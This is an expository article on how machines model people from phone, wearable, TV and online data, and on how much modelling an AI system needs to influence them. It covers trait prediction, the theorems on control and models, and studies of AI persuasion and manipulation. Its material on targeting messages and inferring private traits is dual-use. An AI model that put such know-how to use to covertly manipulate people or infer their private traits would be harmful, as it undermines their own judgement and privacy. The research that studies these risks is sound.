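# Machine models of human behaviour from sensor and digital data, and how much modelling an AI system needs to influence people

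## The data people leave and what it means to model a person

Machine models of human behaviour estimate what a person is like, what condition the person is in or what the person will do next. They use the records that websites, phones, watches and household devices produce in ordinary use. Psychologists, doctors, advertisers and technology companies all use such models, for different reasons and with uneven success. A separate line of research studies how messages, prompts and, more recently, conversations with AI systems change what people believe and do. Many people assume that the system that models a person best will also be best at influencing that person, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

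### Three sources of data

The first source is the digital trace, a record people leave when they use an online service, such as a like, post, click, search or purchase. Platforms hold these records in bulk, but outside researchers often depend on users to request a copy of their own data and pass it on, and few do. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users cited in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), about 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those did so. These donors, roughly a quarter of the sample, may well differ from the rest.

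The second source is passive sensing by phones and wearables, which collects data without the person having to do anything. The third is household and other connected devices, such as televisions and smart speakers. An invented example, set between half past six and half past seven on a weekday evening, illustrates what each source records and misses.

As a woman walks home from the station, her phone can log its position about once a second, to within 30 to 50 feet, and its accelerometer takes between 5 and 100 readings a second. *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Kiang and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures for Beiwe, their research app for Android phones. Her watch calculates her heart rate every second and keeps an average for each minute, as the Fitbit and Pixel watches in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) do.

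At home she leaves the phone on the kitchen counter. While she cooks, it registers no movement, and only her watch counts her steps. The app scans for Bluetooth devices for one minute in every five and finds another phone nearby, which could be her partner's or a neighbour's next door. When she texts her sister, the app logs the time, the direction, a scrambled version of the number and the message's length in characters, so it can't distinguish an apology from a shopping list of the same length. Later she looks at running shoes on a shop's website but doesn't buy any. The shop keeps her searches and clicks, which don't show that the shoes were for her father.

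She turns on the television. Many smart sets identify what is on the screen by capturing frames and matching a compressed "fingerprint" of them against a library. Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, monitored the network traffic of two such sets. During ordinary broadcasts in Britain, an LG set contacted the matching servers every 15 seconds and a Samsung set every minute. Both also contacted the servers when used as a display for a laptop or games console. During Netflix and YouTube, the traffic fell so far that the sets were probably sending no fingerprints. So when she switches to Netflix, the television's maker probably stops receiving data on what she watches, while Netflix gains a digital trace of it. Neither company's record establishes who was watching.

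A jump in heart rate might come from climbing stairs, watching a film or having an argument. Missing readings are just as ambiguous. A low step count can mean an idle day, but the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, points out in *What information do IoT products use?* that it can also mean a faulty device, a watch left in a drawer or an afternoon of cycling. A watch also reports some things it doesn't measure, such as sleep, which it infers from movement and pulse.

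Coverage varies between people too. *OpenMHC* (2026) is a data collection for wearable foundation models, which are large models that developers train on unlabelled sensor data and then adapt to many tasks. Its training portion has phone step counts from 3,437 people, watch heart rates from 3,004 and sleep records from 1,052.

Torous and colleagues estimate that Beiwe collects about a million observations per person per day. Hardly any of these observations help explain why the person did anything.

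### From human models to digital phenotyping

Engineers saw that gap early. In November 2006 (often cited as 2007), Pantic, Pentland and colleagues published *Human Computing and Machine Understanding of Human Behavior*, a survey of what it would take to build interfaces "based on human models", which would anticipate what people wanted without waiting for typed commands. They wrote that a machine would have to answer six questions about the person in front of it: who, where, what, how, when and why. Researchers had made the most progress on "who", because security agencies and companies paid for face recognition. "Why" was the hardest to answer because it required some understanding of the person's intentions.

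Programs of the time that recognised emotions from faces or voices were 64% to 98% accurate, but they were tested on three to seven emotions that 5 to 40 people expressed deliberately. The programs that used faces typically needed a near-frontal view, constant light and no beard or glasses.

Alex Pentland, who co-wrote the survey, had already collected behavioural data without cameras. Eagle and Pentland (2005), in *Reality mining*, gave 100 students and staff at MIT a Nokia phone with logging software and followed them for nine months. The phones recorded calls, nearby Bluetooth devices, mobile phone masts, application use and whether the phone was charging, but not what anyone said or wrote. The study produced about 450,000 hours of data on daily life, a scale that the earlier custom-built sensors could not reach.

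Medicine took up the idea. Torous and colleagues introduced the term "digital phenotyping" in 2016 for the moment-by-moment measurement of a person's traits and behaviour in daily life, through phones and other personal devices. They hoped to catch the warning signs of relapse in schizophrenia, which often appear outside the clinic, but acknowledged that little evidence yet connected passive phone data to clinical measures. They started with a pilot of 20 patients. Since the 2006 survey, the data had become much richer, and researchers had mostly stopped asking why people behave as they do.

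### Five depths of modelling

"Model" can mean anything from a single average to a theory of someone's mind. The field has no agreed scale, but one can order models by how much they represent about the individual.

The shallowest kind of model is a response model, which estimates how people on average react to a message or action. Suppose a clinic sends a reminder text to half its patients, chosen at random, and 65% of them turn up, compared with 60% of the others. The clinic can use this result to estimate how much reminders raise attendance on average, but not how any particular patient would respond to one.

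A trait profile describes lasting characteristics such as age, politics, sociability or taste. According to Anselmi and colleagues, Samsung and LG use viewing records to sort people into audience segments for advertisers. A person model is a representation that lets a system predict a particular person better than it could by assuming they are average, so a profile like this counts as one only if knowing the person's segment improves the prediction.

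A state estimate is a guess at someone's current condition, such as asleep, stressed or at work. Eagle and Pentland built one with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assumes a person is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly. In their model, each state made certain phone masts and Bluetooth devices likely to appear, and the odds of moving between states depended on the hour and on whether it was a weekend. After a month of data from several people, the model could typically tell home, work and elsewhere apart with over 95% accuracy. Medical versions are meant to estimate harder states. *Software Reference Architecture for Real-Time Mobile Digital Phenotyping* mentions forecasts of low blood sugar in people with diabetes, based on their physical activity and insulin records.

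A simulated respondent is a program, now usually a language model, that answers as a given person would. A pollster might give the model a voter's age, town and past survey answers and have it fill in next month's questionnaire. Developers also use simulated users to test whether chatbots manipulate people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, object that the quality of such tests depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real people, and they ran experiments with 10,101 human participants.

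The deepest kind of model is a causal model of a person's beliefs and goals. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to treat beliefs and desires as causes of action. If a man is walking towards a café that closed an hour ago, a system with such a model represents that he wants coffee and believes the café is open. It can therefore predict that telling him in one sentence that the café has closed will make him turn back, even if it has no record of how earlier walkers reacted to being told something similar.

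A deeper model of a person is not necessarily more accurate. An average over a million people can easily give a better prediction of one person's behaviour than an elaborate but mistaken theory of that person.

### Describing, predicting and changing

A model of a person, shallow or deep, can be used to describe the person, predict what they will do, or change what they do. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that the model will succeed at the next.

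In Eagle and Pentland's data, people whose past behaviour was recorded equally well were not equally predictable. The phones logged everyone's whereabouts in the same way, but some groups had more regular weeks than others. The researchers measured how irregular each group's week was by calculating its entropy. A random week would score about 60. First-year undergraduates at the MIT Media Lab scored 47.3, while faculty and staff scored about 30. The log describes a first-year's past week about as well as a professor's, but it is much less useful for predicting the first-year's next week.

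Influencing people is harder than predicting their behaviour, because changing a good predictor of an outcome may not change the outcome. Suppose people who use their phones at three in the morning are more likely to be in low spirits the next day. A model can use that correlation to predict mood. But if the same illness causes both the sleeplessness and the low mood, an app that locks the phone at midnight will remove the signal without improving the mood. If the phone use itself keeps people awake, locking the phone may help. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the logs alone, but they can with an experiment that locks some phones at random.

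Predicting who will miss an appointment can even lead a clinic to text the wrong patients. Suppose it can afford only 100 reminder texts. Among its 100 sickest patients, 20 would attend without a text and 21 with one. Among 100 forgetful patients, 60 would attend without a text and 70 with one. A model that predicts missed appointments would pick the sickest group, where the texts gain one attendance instead of ten. A more accurate model of the same kind would make this mistake more reliably. The clinic needs to estimate whose attendance a text would change, rather than who is likely to miss an appointment. It may not need to model individual patients at all, since the original reminder raised attendance by five percentage points without using information about anyone.

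### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers classify the forms of influence differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats influence as the broadest term, covering coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses threats or irresistible incentives, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could in theory resist. It can be rational, relying on relevant facts and sound reasons, or manipulative. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, which degrades the person's own decision-making. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without lying, for example by playing on a friend's guilt.

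Some other authors count force and threats as persuasion, while others reserve the word for honest argument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) follows the common view that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, but the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the idea that it must be hidden. One workable approach is to use persuasion as the wider term and manipulation only for influence that works covertly or bypasses a person's judgement.

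This distinction is hard to apply in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence but also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Experiments have the same problem, because they can measure how much a chatbot influenced people without showing whether it manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to an AI model with people who read information cards. They called the resulting difference in beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because sound arguments, manipulative ones or a mixture could have produced it.

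None of these definitions requires knowledge of the individual. A message that plays on the fear of loss exploits a bias that most people share, and the same message can be sent to a million strangers. Personalisation, which means changing an output because of information about its recipient, is a separate technique that honest advice can also use.

### How studies measure success

Prediction studies mostly report an AUC or a correlation. AUC (area under the curve) is used for yes-or-no outcomes and is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients who missed an appointment had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who attended had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who missed with one who attended, and the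 model scores the patient who missed higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. With an AUC of about 0.88, a model might catch 80% of cases while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. If 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, it would raise 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

Correlation, written *r*, applies to quantities such as a personality score. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance (the spread between people) that the prediction explains, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%. If scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points, guessing the average for everyone produces a typical error of 10 points, and a model with *r* = 0.3 reduces it to about 9.5. Such a model is nearly useless for judging one person, though it can still be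 useful across a million people.

Studies of influence report the difference between groups. The clinic's reminder raised attendance from 60% to 65%, an effect of 5 percentage points. The odds of attending were 65 to 35 (1.86) with the text and 60 to 40 (1.5) without it, so the odds ratio is 1.86 divided by 1.5, or 1.24. The same odds ratio means a much smaller gain when the behaviour is rare. If only 1% of people do something, an odds ratio of 1.24 raises that to about 1.2%, a gain of less than a quarter of a percentage point. Researchers also compute odds ratios from ordinary records, without an experiment. Those ratios describe associations, and acting on an association may not change what people do.

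Beliefs and moods have no natural unit, so researchers often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation. If a conversation moves average agreement with a policy from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who had the conversation would then agree more strongly than about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

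## Theory: when does control need a model of what is controlled?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains a famous theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who wants to control a complex system has to model it, and that the brain must model its surroundings for the same reason, but their proof supports a much weaker claim. People often cite the title as if it were the theorem. The clinic in the earlier example seems to contradict the title, because it raised attendance by sending everyone the same text, without modelling any patient.

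### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z (its unpredictability) is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

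Suppose that in the same state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to a hit and sometimes one that leads to a miss. If it instead always chose the action leading to whichever outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would be more uneven and their entropy would be lower. So this regulator isn't optimal, and an optimal one must produce a single outcome in each state. It might still pick at random between two actions with the same outcome, but a designer can remove that randomness without affecting the result. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

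The word "every" in the title is therefore wrong. Conant and Ashby partly concede this, noting that some optimal regulators are not models, but they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. The larger problem is that the theorem requires very little of a "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input would qualify.

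Even a constant rule counts as a model under the theorem. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator is then a putter fixed at one angle, such as 63 degrees. Because this angle is the same wherever the hole is, it is trivially a function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a model of the hole. By this standard, the clinic that texts everybody has a model of its patients. It therefore no longer conflicts with the theorem, but the theorem loses most of its interest.

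Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. In its classical form, it covers linear systems whose rules don't change over time. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a class of disturbances if it has to cancel them exactly, and keep doing so when the equipment differs slightly from its specification. For example, it needs an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors, to cancel a constant disturbance, and an oscillator to cancel a regular oscillation.

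An on/off thermostat contains no integrator, so the room's temperature cycles around the setting, but the house is still comfortable. Only exact control requires the controller to contain a copy, and even then the copy is of the disturbance rather than of the whole room. Ruffini adds that no equally general version of the principle holds for nonlinear systems without further assumptions. This matters here because people are unlikely to respond linearly. Ten reminders, for example, don't have ten times the effect of one. Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model is also too loose, because it includes a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length follows the height of the ground.

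### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slogan's general idea but changes what "model" means. At each step in the paper's setup, an agent acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new internal state, while the environment changes in response to the action. Everything is deterministic, but the agent may see only part of its environment. An observer picks a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the agent and environment stay in the good set for ever.

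A toy thermostat shows how a simple controller can be said to have beliefs. Suppose the good set is any temperature from 19 to 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the reading reaches 24 and on when it falls to 20. Once this cycle is running, the room is always between 20 and 23 degrees in the thermostat's "on" state and between 21 and 24 in its "off" state. An observer can call those ranges the thermostat's beliefs. After each reading, they change as a reasonable person's beliefs would if that person were also allowed to forget details, and they always lie inside the good set.

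Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator (an agent that can keep the pair in the good set) as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. Conversely, if such an interpretation exists with the true environment as the model, the agent is a good regulator. The theorem doesn't require the observer to use the true environment as the model, and a simpler one may be more practical.

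The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, so an observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the door is in one of the positions in which it stays open. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who rules out suspects one by one, whose attributed beliefs would change to reflect what the detective has found out. Both have a "model" in the theorem's sense, and the theorem doesn't measure the difference between them. So a successful influencer of people must have a model, but only in the sense that a doorstop has one. The more useful question is what would force that model to be rich.

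### Many goals and many steps

One case in which control needs a model is when the regulator must store information before it knows its task. For example, a receptionist might read a patient's file in the morning and keep only a short note for the afternoon. If the only decision will be whether to send a reminder, one word is enough. If the doctor might ask anything about the patient's condition, the note must include everything in the file that bears on it. Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem makes this idea precise. It assumes that the regulator decides optimally, receives its information before it knows the task, and stores no more than it needs. It also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge call for different choices in at least one task. Under those conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to a full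 probability distribution over the system's states, given what it has observed, which most people would call a model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from competence alone, with no assumption about memory. The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions and doesn't randomise. People can give it goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ = 0.2 means its chance is at least 80% of the best possible agent's.

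The proof works by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a sticky button works 70% of the time, but the questioner doesn't know this. The questioner offers the agent two goals: turn left first and then have the button work at most *k* times in ten presses, or turn right first and then have it work more than *k* times. The agent's first turn shows which goal it treats as more likely to succeed. An optimal agent turns right for every *k* up to 6, because seven or more successes have a 65% chance, and left from *k* = 7, because eight or more have only a 38% chance. From this switch, the questioner can estimate that the button's reliability is near 70%. Repeating the process for every action and every pair of states gives the questioner an approximate table of how the whole environment behaves, using only the agent's choices.

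If P is the true probability of some transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a flawless agent, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and within 0.01 when it can handle 5,001. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, it must handle 101 sub-goals for the estimate to be within 0.1. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the error bound at 51 sub-goals is about two percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. A very competent agent can therefore still be badly wrong about unusual reactions.

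Richens and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction, which matters at least as much for influence. If an agent only pursues goals that its next action achieves or fails to achieve, its choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even when they are optimal. Such an agent doesn't need to have learned a predictive model. Getting somebody to click a link is roughly this kind of goal, but getting them to change doctor, keep the new appointments and persuade a brother to do the same depends on more than the agent's next action.

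Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that a large class of imperfect agents, those whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, cannot be competent at every goal. However lenient the standard, such an agent falls below it on some long enough goal. The paper proposes testing an agent on goals that isolate a single transition, such as logging in during a web task, and inferring an accurate model only of the transitions where it passes. Its error bound shrinks faster than the 2025 formula's. For a flawless agent with nine sub-goals, the new bound is 0.05, while the 2025 formula gives 0.25 at P = 0.5. But the procedure compares the agent with the true probability, so it checks a model of something the tester already understands.

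This weakens the original theorem less than it seems to, because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only *n* particular goals. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, they also recovered the transition probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that agents can only partly see.

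Whether a recoverable table should be called a "world model" is a separate question. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program models the game. Their definition requires a simple representation of the world's state inside the network. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain the information in the table, but they make no claim about how the agent represents it internally and say that the agent might not use it to plan.

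### From environments to people

These theorems are about environments in general, not people specifically. Applying them to a person is an inference that strains several of their assumptions. They assume that transition probabilities stay fixed, but someone who has fallen for a false "last chance" offer may react differently to the next one. Also, few systems that influence people see more than a small part of a person's circumstances.

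With that caution, the results suggest that a system with one narrow goal may need very little modelling, while a system that could steer people towards many different goals over many steps would need a good deal more. For a system that deals with a stream of strangers, knowing how people react on average could be enough, but a system that deals with one person for months has to predict that person. The theorem doesn't require theory of mind in either case, because the model could be a table of reactions that doesn't include beliefs or desires.

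Adapting to changes in the environment is another kind of flexibility, and it may require more modelling. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A system that could still influence someone after they lost a job or moved abroad would be closer to that case.

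Having an accurate model also doesn't imply control, since a system could predict everything a person does and still have no way to change any of it.

### The value of personal information

The theorems so far concern whether a model must exist. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains an older theorem, published by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd in 2004, about how much information control requires. The theorem compares "blind" policies, which ignore the state of the environment, with "sighted" ones, which respond to it. Earplugs are blind because they reduce noise without measuring it, while noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they measure the sound and produce its inverse. According to the theorem, a policy can reduce entropy beyond what the best blind policy could achieve by at most the number of bits of information that its action carries about the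 state.

In one of the post's examples, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs all zeros. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. That string has 5 bits of entropy. A player who sees none of its digits can lower the output's entropy only to 4.94 bits, one who sees two can reach 4.63, and one who sees all five can reach zero. The player's information limits how much extra control they can gain, but they can also waste that information, for instance by always entering the opposite of what the computer picked.

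A clinic or an advertiser cares about responses rather than entropy, so the quantity it needs is slightly different. Let Y be the outcome, *a* the action (which message to send) and X the facts available about a person. The value of personal information is

V = E[max over *a* of E(Y | *a*, X)] − max over *a* of E(Y | *a*)

E stands for an average. The first term is the average result if the sender picks the best message for each person based on X. The second is the average result if everyone gets whichever single message is best overall. V can't be negative, since the sender can always ignore X. The averages have to describe what happens when the sender actually sends each message, and measuring that usually takes an experiment.

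Suppose first that every person has a 10% chance of responding to message A and a 13% chance of responding to message B. B is then the best message both for each person and overall, so V is 13% − 13% = 0, and profiling people would not help the sender choose between the messages. The sender only needs to find out that B is better. A trial with about 1,770 people per message has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided).

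That remains true even if a profile predicts responses very well. Suppose keen people respond to A 15% of the time and to B 18%, while reluctant people respond 5% and 8% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the averages are still 10% and 13%. Knowing who is keen makes each person's forecast much better, but B is the better message for both groups, so V is still zero.

In the second case, half the people respond to A 16% of the time and to B 8%, and the other half do the reverse. Each message averages 12%, so a trial that compares only the averages finds no difference, and the sender might conclude that the choice of message doesn't matter. Knowing which half each person belongs to, which is one bit of information per person, raises the response rate from 12% to 16%, so V is four percentage points, or a third more responses.

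The bit also has to be accurate. If a profile puts people in the correct half with probability *q*, the response rate is 8% + 8% × *q*. A profile that is right 75% of the time gives 14%, half the possible gain. One that is right 60% of the time gives 12.8%, and a coin toss brings the rate back to 12%. How useful a person model is for influence therefore depends on both how accurately it sorts people and how much the best action differs between them. Later experiments that vary what an AI knows about the person measure the combined effect.

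### Learning the best message by trial and error

The sender in the first case doesn't need to run a separate trial. A trial with 1,770 people per message loses about 53 responses by sending A, the less effective message, to half of them. A bandit algorithm reduces that loss by sending the better message more often while it is still learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has a similar problem. The gambler has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far.

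Thompson sampling is a common version. For each message, the algorithm counts how many people responded and how many didn't. These counts define a range of plausible response rates, which narrows as data accumulate. For each new person, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each message's range and sends the message with the higher draw. It then updates the counts.

After 100 sends of each message, with 10 responses to A and 13 to B, the plausible ranges for the two response rates overlap a lot, and the algorithm sends B about three-quarters of the time. With 100 and 130 responses after 1,000 sends of each, it would send B about 98% of the time. By then it would have settled on the better message to send everyone while storing only four numbers, which form a response model but don't describe any person.

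The same algorithm fails in the second case. Both messages average 12% however long it runs, so it drifts between them and never reaches 16%. If it is given the one bit that identifies each person's half, it can keep separate counts for each half, eight numbers instead of four, and learn to send A to one half and B to the other. This is easier to learn than the first case because the gap between the messages within each half is eight points rather than three. An ordinary trial would need about 255 people per message in each half, or 1,020 in all, compared with 3,540 for the first case.

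Trial and error of this kind depends on quick, countable feedback. Feed-ranking systems get it within seconds, whenever somebody clicks or scrolls past. A campaign to change how people vote in two years gets almost none, so it has to rely on a prediction of how people will react.

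## Prediction studies: online traces and a person's own words

Researchers have most often tested predictions about individuals on personality, because they can check the predictions against a questionnaire. They usually collect digital traces from people who have also filled in the questionnaire, fit a model that links the two, and apply it to people whose answers were not used to fit it. Burr and Cristianini (2019), in *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, note that such a model predicts traits as the questionnaire's designers defined them, so it can be no more valid than the questionnaire.

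### From likes to traits

The best-known study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who shared them through an app that offered personality tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things to like, and entered a 1 for every like and a 0 everywhere else. The average person had liked 170 things, so about 99.7% of the table was zeros.

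A regression on that many nearly empty columns would mostly fit coincidences. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a technique that finds groups of columns that tend to go together. If people who like one hiking page also tend to like other hiking pages and a brand of boots, a single "component" can stand in for all of those columns, and each person gets a score for how closely their likes follow it. Kosinski and colleagues kept the 100 strongest components for most predictions, which turned each person into a list of 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. They then predicted age, for example, as

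age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

and chose the weights that best fitted people of known age. For yes-or-no attributes they used logistic regression, which converts a similar sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the people, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

Likes could help predict a trait without obviously revealing it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as likes for Britney Spears. Liking curly fries, which has no apparent connection to intelligence, was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

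For group membership, the AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.85 for political side, but only 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated. For numerical measures, the correlation was 0.75 for age and 0.39 for intelligence. For the "Big Five" personality traits that most psychologists use, it was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and about 0.3 for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The lowest correlation was 0.17, for satisfaction with life.

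Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used the same approach to compare a model with human judges, with 86,220 volunteers and a 100-question personality test. Predictions from Facebook likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse.

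The comparison somewhat favoured the model. The friends answered only ten questions, and the researchers had fitted the model to people's descriptions of themselves, while the friends gave their own opinions. A friend who correctly judged someone to be less agreeable than they claimed would count as wrong. But the model's judgements also predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the friends' did, and some outcomes better than the self-ratings. The likes evidently carried information beyond people's descriptions of themselves.

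### Why groups are easier to predict than traits

Much of the apparent gap in accuracy between an AUC of 0.85 for politics and a correlation of 0.40 for extraversion comes from the use of different measures. If a model predicts extraversion with a correlation of 0.4, and both the predictions and the scores follow bell curves, its AUC is 0.68 for telling extraverts from introverts when people are split at the median. The AUC rises to about 0.86 when the comparison is between the most extraverted tenth and the least extraverted tenth, because this leaves out everybody in the middle, who are the hardest to tell apart.

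Political labels can also leave out people with less definite views. Only 9,752 of Kosinski and colleagues' volunteers had political views on record, and people who state their politics on a profile probably hold clearer views than those who don't. This affects how accurate a model appears. In a study of Twitter hashtags that Burr and Cristianini describe, a classifier correctly identified the party allegiance of 91% of politicians, 84% of politically active users and 68% of users who rarely mentioned politics.

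Questionnaires are also noisy. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, and Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that predictions from likes came close to this, at 0.43. That is a low standard, since the test had just 20 questions for all five traits. A good predictor could exceed 0.50 because it wouldn't share the noise in the second score. In standard test theory, the best possible predictor of a score with a reliability of 0.50 would correlate with that score at the square root of 0.50, about 0.71.

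### What the reviews found

Later studies of social media have mostly found results in the same range. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. It reports an average of 0.3 for a similar meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*. With a correlation of 0.3, the predictions explain only 9% of the variance between people.

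Burr and Cristianini's review was broader, covering 26 studies that used faces, typing, gait, eye movements and brain scans as well as online traces. They concluded that machines can infer something about many psychological characteristics. The review wasn't systematic, and the studies reported success in too many different units for a meaningful average. Some studies were also tiny. One tracked the eye movements of 42 students as they walked around a campus and bought something from a shop. Its predictions beat chance for four of the Big Five traits but scored 30.8% for openness, below the 33% expected from guessing.

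The largest body of evidence on language comes from studies using LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as negative emotion. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 samples totalling 85,724 people. On average, 52 word categories explained 5.1% of the variance in people's ratings of their own personality (a correlation of about 0.23) and 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings.

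A program that counts words is much better at predicting how others rate a person than how the person rates themselves. One possible reason is that observers judge partly by how people talk and write, and share ideas about what, say, an anxious person sounds like. Some of those ideas are right, since 20 of the 260 pairings of a trait with a word category held for both observers' ratings and self-ratings. But a system trained on observers' ratings could look very accurate while having learned mostly their stereotypes.

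### Language models as readers

Word counts ignore context, so LIWC counts "mad" as anger even in "mad about you". Language models take context into account, and they can guess traits without anyone first collecting thousands of questionnaires. Their early results on personality were still no better than those from likes. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman gave transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences to GPT-4.1 Mini and to models from Meta and DeepSeek. They concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was limited and urged caution about clinical use. All of these models are now well behind the best.

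Demographic facts are easier to infer. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then had Llama-3.3-70B infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, well above the scores for always guessing the largest group. The first 5% of a history was nearly enough to reach the scores for country and gender.

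The errors were systematic. In its explanations for its guesses, the model treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English that they were American and contemporary interests that they were young. It classified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Averaged over everyone, this is a person model, because it does better than treating people as typical, but for a middle-aged woman in Lahore who writes software, it could easily be worse than no model.

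### Simulating a named person

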